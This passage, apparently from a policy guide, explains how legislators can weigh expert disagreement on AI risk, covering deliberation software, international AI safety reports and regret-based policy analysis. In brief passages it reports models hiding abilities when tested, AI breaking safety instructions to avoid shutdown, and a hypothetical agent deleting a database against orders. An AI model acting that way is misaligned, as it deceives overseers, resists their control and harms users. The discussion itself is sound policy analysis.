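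The same project later covered AI regulation. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), 104 people had voted on Polis by 17 December 2024, and the software sorted them into five opinion groups. Three days later, 44 people attended a workshop in Taipei, where the online results guided the discussion. The workshop participants had volunteered, so they may not have been typical of the public. The online opinion groups were also small, averaging about 21 people each.

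Small and colleagues say that the software needs dozens of people and dozens of statements, so a parliamentary committee would often have too few witnesses to use it. It also works badly with yes-or-no questions, so "What should the law do about the largest AI developers?" would be a better prompt than "Should audits be compulsory?" Agreement on a statement does not show that it is a priority, because people can accept a statement without caring much about it.

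### A language model as mediator

Polis can only select from statements that participants have written. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had a language model write new ones. They named the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

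Typically, five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The software used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. The participants ranked them and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to draft revised statements for a new vote.

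To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 further groups and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, about 126 words compared with 105, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

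The criticism round helped too. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they saw it last, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Groups ranked revisions that took account of their criticisms above revisions by a version of the system that had not seen the criticisms.

Participants' own positions also moved closer together after they used the system, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions directly. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. If 80 per cent agree that taxes are too high and 20 per cent disagree, the result is 60 points. A higher figure means the group is less divided, but it doesn't mean the group is right.

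Later writers raised other concerns. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a mostly favourable essay, warns that people cannot easily check how a language model turned their opinions into a group statement. The model may also predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, and the simulated election would then misrepresent their votes. The essay adds that after the criticism round, the system gave minority views more weight than their numbers justified, which some groups might welcome and others resent. Participants who write only to a machine never have to answer each other, and *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical results but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic discussion depends.

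### Agreement through vagueness

A mediator who tries to maximise approval has a reason to be vague, and so does anyone drafting an official report that needs wide agreement. Tessler and colleagues trained their system to win approval. Outside judges found the system's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', which suggests that the system's statements were not simply bland. But the human mediators also earned a bonus for winning the group's approval, so the comparison does not show how specific either kind of statement was.

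Taiwan's Uber consultation shows how much wording matters. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Both sides wanted fair regulation but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, so a minister who acted on "fair regulation" alone could have tightened the rules or left them unchanged.

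Researchers have tested Polis and the Habermas Machine mainly with members of the public, not with AI risk experts. Experts disagree about facts and forecasts as well as preferences, and wide support does not make a factual claim true. For example, even if every group agreed that auditors can detect hidden abilities in AI systems, someone would still have to test that claim.

An adviser who uses the software can guard against vagueness by entering the same proposal in several versions, from general to specific. Here is an invented result for 20 worried and 20 sceptical experts:

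| Statement | Worried experts who agree | Sceptics who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of powerful AI are beneficial | 19 | 18 | 0.79 |
| The law should require outside audits of the largest developers | 18 | 13 | 0.55 |
| A regulator should choose the auditors, and developers should pay them | 17 | 11 | 0.45 |
| Developers may not release a model until the auditors approve it | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |

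The vaguest statement gets the most support across the opposed groups, but it would change nothing if it became law. Sceptics' support falls most sharply when auditors gain a veto over AI releases. An adviser could draft a bill without the veto, or ask the sceptics what evidence of danger would justify delaying a release.

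## International scientific reports on AI

A joint statement carries only the authority of its signatories. Governments wanted more authority than that, so they turned to scientific assessments, in which appointed experts set out what researchers know, how sure they are and what they dispute. Two bodies now publish such assessments of AI every year. One began at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the other belongs to the United Nations (UN).

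### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes what general-purpose AI systems can do, what new risks they create and how people can manage those risks. It is the second full edition in a series commissioned by the governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs the series, and just over 30 people, mostly from universities and research institutes, write the text.

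The report's contributors include people with opposed forecasts. Kapoor, who views AI as a normal technology, helped write it, and Narayanan and Hinton are senior advisers. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed it informally. Their involvement makes the report harder for either side to dismiss.

The report's introduction counts more than 100 people in "the writing team", but this includes an advisory panel whose members gave only technical feedback. An adviser would therefore be wrong to tell her committee that 100 experts wrote the report. Twenty-nine countries nominated members of the panel, as did the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, whose companies develop many of the leading AI systems.

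Bengio has final responsibility for the report. The writers consider comments from the advisory panel, senior advisers, campaign groups and companies, and adopt those they think appropriate. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the report. Developers that an audit law would cover could therefore object to a passage but not veto it.

Research on AI moves too fast for the writers to rely only on peer-reviewed papers. For the first edition, in January 2025, they also judged sources by their originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the interim report of 2024 had no way to use confidential or classified data. This is a serious gap, because the companies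 that build the newest models hold much of the best evidence on them.

The interim report included a dissent from Ireland's representative, who thought its general tone "excessively negative". In the introduction to the 2026 edition, the writers acknowledge only that contributors "differ on some points". The edition also carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government. A legislator therefore cannot quote a sentence from it as Hinton's opinion, or as the position of a country that nominated an adviser.

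### The UN's panel of 40

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the second body in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They produce one report a year, plus shorter briefs as they see fit. Their work covers only non-military AI, so they cannot assess autonomous weapons.

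According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Newsday reports that the Assembly voted overwhelmingly for the appointments, but that the United States strongly objected. Two Americans sit on the panel. In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

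The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. The report covers far more topics than the Safety Report, including farming, schools, children's rights and the environment. The haste led to some inconsistencies. For example, according to the executive summary, over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. The chapter on the economy puts the figure at roughly 60 per cent, counts from 1940 and limits the claim to the United States.

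The resolution contains no rule on how the members should reach agreement. The members describe their report as "a broad consensus" and add that nobody has to endorse every point. They also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement (presumably meaning "unanimous"). An earlier UN group, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, used almost the same disclaimer but claimed only a "majority consensus". Neither phrase shows how many members objected, or to what. If 15 of the 40 had doubts about the passage on independent testing, for example, a legislator could not tell from the report.

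She should also be careful about treating the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio leads both, and at least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The overlap may help the two bodies coordinate, but if both reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

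### Findings that come close to advice

Neither body is meant to tell legislators how to vote. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. The UN General Assembly wants its panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". That phrase does not explicitly ban recommendations, but the United Nations interprets it to mean that the panel will not "prescribe policy".

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't always keep to this in its preliminary report. It writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems. It also argues that banning all minors from generative AI would cut them off from useful applications in education and health. These are policy judgements, and reasonable experts dispute them.

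The panel comes close to recommending audits. It observes that the companies largely design the tests of their own systems and choose most of the data that government experts see. It concludes that without independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". A supporter of compulsory audits could quote this in a debate, but the passage does not compare audits with other measures, such as making developers pay for harm, or estimate what audits would cost.

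The same chapter is more useful for deciding what an audit law should contain. Models may recognise that they are being tested and hide what they can do. One response is to train a second program to judge whether a model is being honest from its internal activity. Outsiders can use this method on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than customers have. A bill that required audits but let the developer decide the level of access could prevent auditors from using this method.

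People connected with the panel have been less restrained than its mandate. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel then presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Bengio calls for "a coordinated international and democratic approach" in *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. These are the opinions of two well-informed people, and an adviser should not cite them as findings of the panel. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the panel plans to publish further briefs, and an annual report for the next Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

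### Loss of control in both reports

Both bodies discuss the danger that people lose control of AI, a subject on which experts disagree strongly. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control in their executive summary as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not define the term in its summary or in its discussion of AI agents, where it warns that "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act.

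Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a customer database against instructions, and staff shut it down an hour later. This is not a loss of control under the Safety Report's definition, because staff had a clear way to stop the agent, but the UN panel's phrase could easily include it. Two witnesses who agree about every event could therefore cite different reports, one to say that loss of control has never happened and the other to say that it already happens.

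The Safety Report's definition also excludes some disasters, such as a dictator using an obedient AI system to suppress an entire country, because the system is under somebody's control. The word "clear" is also open to argument. If the only way to stop an AI system were to switch off most of a country's data centres, experts would disagree about whether that was a clear path. An adviser who applies Chalmers's test would have to ban "clear" as well and ask each witness what they would be willing to shut down.

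After settling the definition, the adviser can look at what the experts expect. The table takes the main statements on the subject from the two executive summaries and the UN panel's discussion of agents, and sorts them by the kinds of premise in the PEEL study.

| Statement, shortened | Report | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls the system or has a clear way to regain control | Safety Report | Definitional |
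| Current systems lack the abilities for this | Safety Report | Factual |
| Models more often tell tests apart from real use | Safety Report | Factual |
| Reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI are lacking | UN panel | Factual |
| In laboratories, AI has broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown | UN panel | Factual |
| More freedom to act raises the risk | UN panel | Causal |
| Using AI to speed up AI research raises the risk | UN panel | Causal |

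Both the worried and the sceptical forecasters could accept all seven statements, because none gives a probability or a date, which is what the two groups disagreed about. The first edition of the Safety Report had already treated loss of control as a risk with only partial evidence, on which experts make very different predictions. Legislators need to know this so that they don't mistake the calm tone of "current systems lack the abilities" for a forecast.

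The UN panel sounds more worried than the Safety Report, but its members may not expect anything different. They had newer evidence, including tests from April 2026 in which an AI model found software flaws that had survived decades of human review. They also seem to use the term more loosely.

The panel handles disagreement better in its chapter on the economy. It reports that cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also cites a large survey in which experts disagreed mostly about how a given speed of AI progress would affect the economy, and much less about the speed itself. An adviser who read this would know that a study of AI progress would leave most of the dispute about growth unresolved. The equivalent for loss of control would be to ask experts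 how likely AI is to reach a stated level of ability and, separately, how likely loss of control would be if it did.

### What the climate panel does differently

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which produces the best-known scientific assessments, inspired the International AI Safety Report. Two of the IPCC's practices would matter to a legislator.

IPCC reports use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent, "likely" at least 66 per cent and "unlikely" at most 33 per cent. Authors also state their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The two scales measure different things. Anyone can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, while an expert might put the chance of losing control of AI at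 5 per cent but have very low confidence in that figure.

The executive summaries of both AI reports use words such as "likely", "plausible" and "may" without defining them. The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and a worried expert who puts it at 40 per cent could both agree with that statement. Meyer's software had to estimate what probability an author meant by a phrase like "highly likely", which a fixed scale would have made unnecessary.

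However, a confidence scale would not settle much about loss of control. The evidence is thin and experts disagree, so the accurate label would often be "low confidence". That label would warn a legislator against relying on any single number, but it would not show her who believes what, or why.

The IPCC also has representatives of 195 governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, after scientists have written the full report. As Pouget and colleagues explain, this gives governments a stake in the findings, which then pass more easily into national and international policy. But the whole process usually takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

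Neither AI body asks governments to approve its text, and the UN panel's findings are not subject to review by the UN itself. This protects the scientists from pressure, but governments can more easily ignore findings they dislike when they haven't approved them.

### Why one report cannot do everything

In July 2024, before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an AI governance group at Oxford held a workshop on how to organise such reports. In the paper that followed, Pouget and colleagues argue that no single body can be scientifically rigorous, fast and politically legitimate at the same time, because each aim gets in the way of another:

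- Involving many governments makes the findings more acceptable, but it slows the work and lets political interests in.
- A broad subject attracts countries that care more about AI's benefits than its dangers, but it leaves less time for the hardest technical questions.
- Relying on peer-reviewed research keeps standards high, but it excludes the newest evidence and the companies' own data.

They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would work with governments to produce a broad report every few years, following the model of the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a narrow report on the risks of the most advanced systems at least once a year, and a permanent international organisation would host it. The table compares the proposal with what exists now.

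| | Proposed in 2024 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **UN report** | | |
| Written by | Scientists with governments | 40 independent experts |
| Government approval | Yes, as at the IPCC | No |
| Published | Every few years | Every year |
| **Independent report** | | |
| Subject | Risks of the most advanced AI | Risks of the most advanced AI |
| Organised by | A permanent international host | Staff from a British government institute and a Canadian research institute |

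The two reports have largely divided the subjects between them. Bengio and colleagues dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright from their 2026 edition, partly to complement the UN's work. But the reports still use similar methods. Independent scientists now write both on a yearly cycle, and nobody is doing the slow work of getting governments to agree on a text.

Pouget and colleagues had warned against this. They feared that a UN report run purely by scientists might contain less about the risks of advanced AI than a specialist report and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. A UN committee on radiation works roughly this way, with governments supplying data and commenting on drafts but not approving them. Pouget and colleagues thought this arrangement suited a stable field like radiation science better than AI. But they conceded that a UN report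 led by scientists would probably be the most viable choice if the world could have only one report.

Their argument draws on the experience of other scientific bodies and has not been tested. It is too early to say whether their fears about the UN panel were justified, though the preliminary report discusses advanced AI at some length. The lack of government approval may not matter much to a national legislator, since her parliament can use the findings whether or not other countries accept them. It matters more if her audit law will only work when several countries adopt similar rules.

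Pouget and colleagues also wanted trusted intermediaries to collect confidential data from AI companies, remove sensitive details and pass the rest to scientists. An audit law could help by requiring auditors to publish a summary of each audit, so that the next international report could use evidence that the companies would otherwise keep private.

### The evidence dilemma

Both reports use the phrase "evidence dilemma", but they explain it differently. Bengio and colleagues write that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. In its summary, the UN panel mentions only the second danger, writing that by the time the evidence exists, "it might be too late" to decide. A legislator who reads only the UN's version could miss that acting early is also risky.

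One drawback of waiting is that evidence about AI quickly goes out of date. The panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued through a two-year parliamentary inquiry into audits, those tasks would become between 11 and 64 times longer, and hardly anyone would still use the systems that the first witnesses had described.

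The case for caution is that a law based on thin evidence may require the wrong tests. Developers would then spend time and money on tests that find nothing, and the public might trust a certificate that means little. Some alarming findings also look weaker when compared with what attackers could already do with a search engine. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that baseline.

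The argument against waiting for more evidence before regulating AI draws on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to exaggerate doubt about smoking and delay regulation. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change although their own internal reports predicted severe harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) concludes from this history that demanding too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, and that calls for more evidence can serve an industry that wants to avoid rules. Dangers that have not yet happened, or that only the companies can measure, will not meet a strict standard of proof, however serious they are.

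Part of this dispute is about the word "evidence". In health policy it usually means clinical trials or observations of patients, while in economic policy it also includes theory and forecasts. A witness who says "there is no evidence that AI could escape human control" may mean it has never happened. Another who says there is plenty may be counting laboratory experiments and theoretical arguments. If they described the experiments without using the word "evidence", they might agree on what happened and disagree only about whether it justifies a law.

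### Laws that produce evidence

Supporters of evidence-based AI policy and the critics who warn about its pitfalls agree on more than their debate suggests. Both cite tobacco and fossil fuels as examples of how companies can abuse a demand for evidence. Both also want governments to pass laws that produce evidence instead of waiting for it. Such laws could have outsiders test models before release, make companies disclose their safety practices, or set up a system for reporting incidents.

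Legislators could also protect independent researchers. Testing a model's safeguards means trying to break them, which usually violates the company's terms of service, so a researcher may lose her account or be sued. In May 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for people who do this work in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Such protection would cost a government little and would not delay any release.

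The dilemma is less severe for outside audits than for a ban on new models. A ban imposes its full burden at once and reveals little about whether the banned models were dangerous. An audit law is also a burden, but each audit adds information that parliament can use to tighten or relax the rules. This works only if people outside the company can judge the results, so auditors would have to disclose who paid them, how long they had, what access they received and whether they were free to publish unfavourable findings.

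A law can also contain automatic triggers, like the specific events in FRI's conditional trees. For example, if two independent auditors find that a model can plan and carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, the law could require the developer to delay the release until better safeguards are in place. A worried expert might expect this to happen within a year. A sceptic might expect it never to happen but could still support the rule, since the audits would then be its only cost.

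Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use. An audit could therefore miss a dangerous ability, and a rule triggered by the audit would then never take effect. The law would need a second trigger that does not depend on the auditors, such as a serious incident after release.

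## Choosing policy options while experts still disagree

An adviser can also leave the disagreement over forecasts unresolved and look for a robust option, one that does acceptably whichever experts are right. She doesn't need both camps to have endorsed the policy in writing, and she doesn't have to choose one expert's view of the world, as an analyst does when testing a law on a Bayesian network of a single argument.

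These methods suit what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot give them reliable probabilities. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* mentions AI catastrophe as a danger that some people see this way.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making began at RAND, an American research institute, in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was studying how imperfect computer models could help with decisions about the next war. Experts' forecasts were unreliable on all these subjects. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes therefore ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring.

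The method has five steps:

1. The people involved agree on their aims, the available policies and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts use a computer model to simulate each policy under a great many different assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a policy fails.
4. They compare the policies under those conditions.
5. They improve the most promising policy, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a planned response to it, and test it again.

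Analysts use the computer mainly to find futures in which people's favourite policy fails. In an early study, RAND analysts compared a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology, both together and neither. They simulated how people and firms adopt new technology, which standard economic models represented poorly. The combination of tax and subsidies was the most robust.

For a bill on audits, the third step might show that audits fail mainly when models can recognise a test and auditors have no access to the models' internal workings. The adviser could then revise the bill to give auditors a right to that access, without knowing how soon such models will arrive.

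### A table of regrets

An adviser with four options and a few witnesses can do a simple version by hand. Regret is the difference between an option's score under a worldview and the best score that any option gets under that worldview:

regret = best available score − score of the chosen option.

The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) traces the rule to work by Wald in 1950 and Savage in 1951. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy, comparing each policy with the best policy for each version of the model.

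The scores in the table below are invented and run from 0 to 10, with regrets in brackets. Under "licensing", a developer needs a government licence to release one of the largest models.

| Option | Fast and dangerous | Ordinary technology | Present harms first | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new duty | 0 (9) | 8 (1) | 1 (7) | 9 |
| Incident reporting | 4 (5) | 9 (0) | 7 (1) | 5 |
| Outside audits | 7 (2) | 6 (3) | 8 (0) | 3 |
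| Licensing | 9 (0) | 1 (8) | 5 (3) | 8 |

Outside audits are the best choice overall, although two of the three worldviews favour something else. A legislator who chooses audits will be at most 3 points below the top-scoring option under any of the three worldviews, whereas with licensing she could be 8 points below it.

The low score for licensing under "ordinary technology" reflects an argument by Narayanan and Kapoor. The blogger oliviahelens, who disagrees with them, summarises it in *AI is Not Normal Technology*: drastic measures against uncontrollable AI would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. This argument is about regret, the harm from acting on the wrong worldview.

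A legislator who is willing to give the worldviews weights can compare averages instead. With equal weights, audits average 7 points, reporting about 6.7, licensing 5 and no new duty 3. If "ordinary technology" gets a weight of w and the other two share the rest equally, the averages of the two leading options are

audits: 7.5 − 1.5w  
reporting: 5.5 + 3.5w.

They are equal when w is 0.4. Above that, reporting has the higher average.

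### Finding the disagreement that matters

Two legislators who give "ordinary technology" weights of 0.1 and 0.35 have very different expectations about AI, but on these scores both would choose audits, so they do not need to settle their disagreement before the vote. Legislators with weights of 0.35 and 0.45 have much closer views but would choose differently.

The split of the remaining weight between the other two worldviews also matters. If "fast and dangerous" gets all of it, reporting overtakes audits only when "ordinary technology" has more than half the total weight. If "present harms first" gets all of it, a quarter for "ordinary technology" is enough.

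The regret rule uses no weights, so a dispute about which worldview is more likely cannot change its result, but a dispute about the scores can. If believers in "ordinary technology" gave audits 3 points instead of 6, the largest regret for audits would rise to 6, and reporting would win with a largest regret of 5. Reporting would win if they gave audits any score below 4. But critics of present harms could lower their score for audits from 8 to 5 without changing any option's largest regret.

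The most useful question for the adviser is therefore how much of a burden audits would be if AI developed like earlier technologies. She can study part of this now by finding out how long audits delay a release and what auditors charge. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends that governments make reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal. The table helps by identifying an uncertainty that could change the vote. A study of when human-level AI will arrive might cost far more without changing the regret result.

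### Applications to AI policy

Few researchers have applied these methods to AI policy. In the main example, *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) examines how governments can keep the economy growing while limiting inequality. He distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over work that people do, from vertical automation, which improves processes machines already carry out. He simulates 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for the two kinds across thousands of futures that differ in the speed of automation, productivity gains and how much tasks depend on one another.

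All the best-performing combinations strongly encouraged vertical automation, whatever the government's aim. Whether governments should also encourage horizontal automation or restrain it depended mostly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without help. A legislator could support vertical automation while seeking better evidence on those two questions.

All the simulated futures come from one economic model, so they cover disagreement about its inputs but not about whether it describes the economy correctly. Sytsma measures robustness as the probability of reaching a goal across these futures, which is a real probability only if the mix of futures reflects how likely each one is. The advice would also be hard to put into law because, according to Sytsma, researchers still need better ways to tell the two kinds of automation apart in actual firms. He judges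 policies by growth and inequality, so his results cannot help legislators vote on safety audits.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) compares policies against AI harms by how much harm they might prevent, their cost, public opinion and political viability. It searches for a varied set of workable policies with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far. The researchers acted as their own panel of experts to demonstrate the method, so the results are not yet a source of advice. They stress that in real use the panel should be made up of policymakers, regulators and others with a stake.

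*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) takes a less mathematical approach. It describes six typical strategies the United States might follow and ends with several "no-regret" steps as a foundation for a full strategy. Two essays on the forum LessWrong, *Rebooting AI Governance* and *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, propose using robust decision making or related methods for AI governance. The second argues that planning for the one to three most likely scenarios is often futile, and that analysts should generate thousands of scenarios and look for policies that work adequately in nearly all of them.

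Economists have also studied policies that change as evidence arrives. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people have different beliefs about how dangerous an AI system is. In the model, a two-stage rule produces the best outcome. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator decides whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it. The rule depends on trials revealing something about the danger. A tax on expected harm doesn't produce the best outcome, partly because the regulator cannot observe what developers expect.

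AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) also proposes a staged approach, matching employment policies to successive waves of AI's economic effects, whereas the usual debate is between people who expect gradual change and those who expect mass displacement.

### Letting experts choose their own criteria

Multicriteria mapping gets its scores from the experts, whereas somebody had to invent those in the worked example. According to the University of Sussex's *Multi Criteria Mapping*, participants from many specialisms and interest groups all judge the same core options and may add others. Each participant uses her own criteria and states how uncertain she is.

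For example, a hypothetical witness gives protecting the public a weight of 70 per cent and keeping costs low a weight of 30 per cent. She then gives each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score out of 10.

| | Protection | Low cost | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | 6 to 9 | 4 to 6 | 5.4 to 8.1 |
| Incident reporting | 5 to 6 | 8 to 9 | 5.9 to 6.9 |

The expert rates audits above reporting in her optimistic scores but below it in her pessimistic ones. When the interviewer asks why her scores for audits vary so widely, she says the low ones assume developers will choose their own auditors. She therefore advises requiring audits if a regulator appoints the auditors, and requiring only reporting otherwise. A single survey rating for "outside audits" would not have captured this condition.

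The result is a separate ranking for each participant, with the reasons for it. An analyst can see whether two experts rank the options differently because they expect different results or because they care about different things. She may also find an option that nearly everyone ranks second.

Researchers developed the method in 1997, according to the STEPS Centre's *Multicriteria Mapping*, and have since used it on subjects including energy, obesity, radioactive waste and the shortage of kidney donors. A full exercise takes months. An adviser with less time could interview six witnesses about four options, but would have to be careful about whom to leave out.

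### Plural advice and honest brokers

Andy Stirling, one of the method's developers, argues in *Keep it complex* (2010) that scientific advice to governments should generally take this form, which he calls "plural and conditional". It should set out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and state the assumptions, values or interests on which each depends.

Stirling's evidence includes 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different ways to produce energy. Many reported little or no uncertainty, yet results across the studies differed by several orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Depending on which study they saw, a minister could call nearly any choice "science-based". Stirling also points out that early warnings about ozone layer damage and the spread of mad cow disease came from dissenters, whom a committee looking for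 consensus might have ignored.

Experts can give conflicting advice without delaying a decision. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons, and still votes on an interest rate. The comparison with AI legislation is imperfect, because the committee's members both advise and decide, and they soon see how the economy responds. Legislators who vote on AI may wait much longer to learn who was right.

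The political scientist Roger Pielke makes a similar case about advisers. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he contrasts the issue advocate, who tries to narrow the choice, often to a single policy, with the "honest broker", who clarifies or widens it. American Scientist repeats his example of a visitor asking where to eat. An advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, while an honest broker describes all the restaurants in town.

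Pielke considers open advocacy essential to democracy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a policy they want as if it followed from science alone. A witness who tells a committee that "the science requires audits" is doing this, because the science does not determine how much delay or expense is acceptable. An honest broker would show the committee all four options and the score at which reporting starts to rank above audits.

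Pielke doubts that one person can be a good honest broker on a highly political subject, since everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. He recommends committees with good connections to policymakers. He also thinks honest brokers are sometimes unnecessary, because advocates may together cover the whole range of options. That is less likely for AI if the loudest advocates want either no new duties or strict licensing. Legislators might then hear very little about incident reporting.

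### Who chooses the worldviews and the options

The result can depend on which worldviews somebody chooses to put in the table. The worked example leaves out the accelerationists. If they scored the four options 10, 8, 2 and 0, the largest regret would rise to 8 for audits but stay at 5 for reporting, so reporting would win.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains that under minimax regret, the choice can also depend on options that nobody picks. If the committee in the example drops licensing as unrealistic, audits and reporting tie, each with a largest regret of 3. If a lobbyist then gets tax relief for AI firms added to the list, with scores of 0, 10 and 0, the largest regret for audits rises to 4 and reporting wins. These changes to the list reverse the committee's decision, even though it would never have chosen licensing or tax relief.

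An adviser can guard against this by limiting the list to measures that parliament could realistically adopt, and by repeating the calculation with each option removed in turn. A new option that is never chosen can change the other options' regrets only if it beats them all under at least one worldview, so she knows which options to check.

A scoring tool cannot be neutral about values either. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which presents a tool for rating AI policies and draws on interviews with 24 experts, concludes that every decision about what to measure and how to weigh it involves a value judgement. Even the headings can cause problems. One expert noted that national security and industrial policy don't belong in the same list, because the first is a goal of policy and the second is a means.

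These objections are serious, but they also apply to the alternatives. Whoever invites people to join a survey panel or write a report is also choosing worldviews, and readers usually cannot recalculate the result with different people. But anyone who dislikes the table can add a column and work out the new regrets in a few minutes. An elected committee could also choose the worldviews itself, in public, and require each party to name one.

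Another answer is to involve non-experts. The STEPS Centre's *Deliberative mapping* describes a process in which a group of citizens and a group of specialists compare the same options in parallel, each using its own priorities, and meet to discuss them. For audits, the citizens might include people refused a loan by software who care about the right to appeal, a criterion that safety researchers could easily overlook.

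### When an extreme view decides the result

Minimax regret does not account for how many people hold a worldview or how plausible it is. If a fourth witness is convinced that only licensing can prevent extinction and scores the options 0, 0, 1 and 10, the largest regret for audits becomes 9, and licensing wins with a largest regret of 8.

Part of the problem is that the rule assumes a point is worth the same under every worldview, but a point may stand for millions of lives under one and a few weeks' delay under another. In the original table, licensing would win if a point under "fast and dangerous" counted for more than four points elsewhere. Two legislators can therefore agree on every entry and still disagree about how to vote, because they value the stakes differently.

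A Lawfare article recommends "maximin", choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, and concludes that governments should regulate AI meaningfully now instead of waiting for better estimates. Maximin also favours audits in the original table, since their worst score is 6 and no other option has a worst score above 4. But maximin is just as sensitive to extreme views as minimax regret. For example, an opponent who thinks regulation would let a hostile country dominate the world can present that as regulation's worst case.

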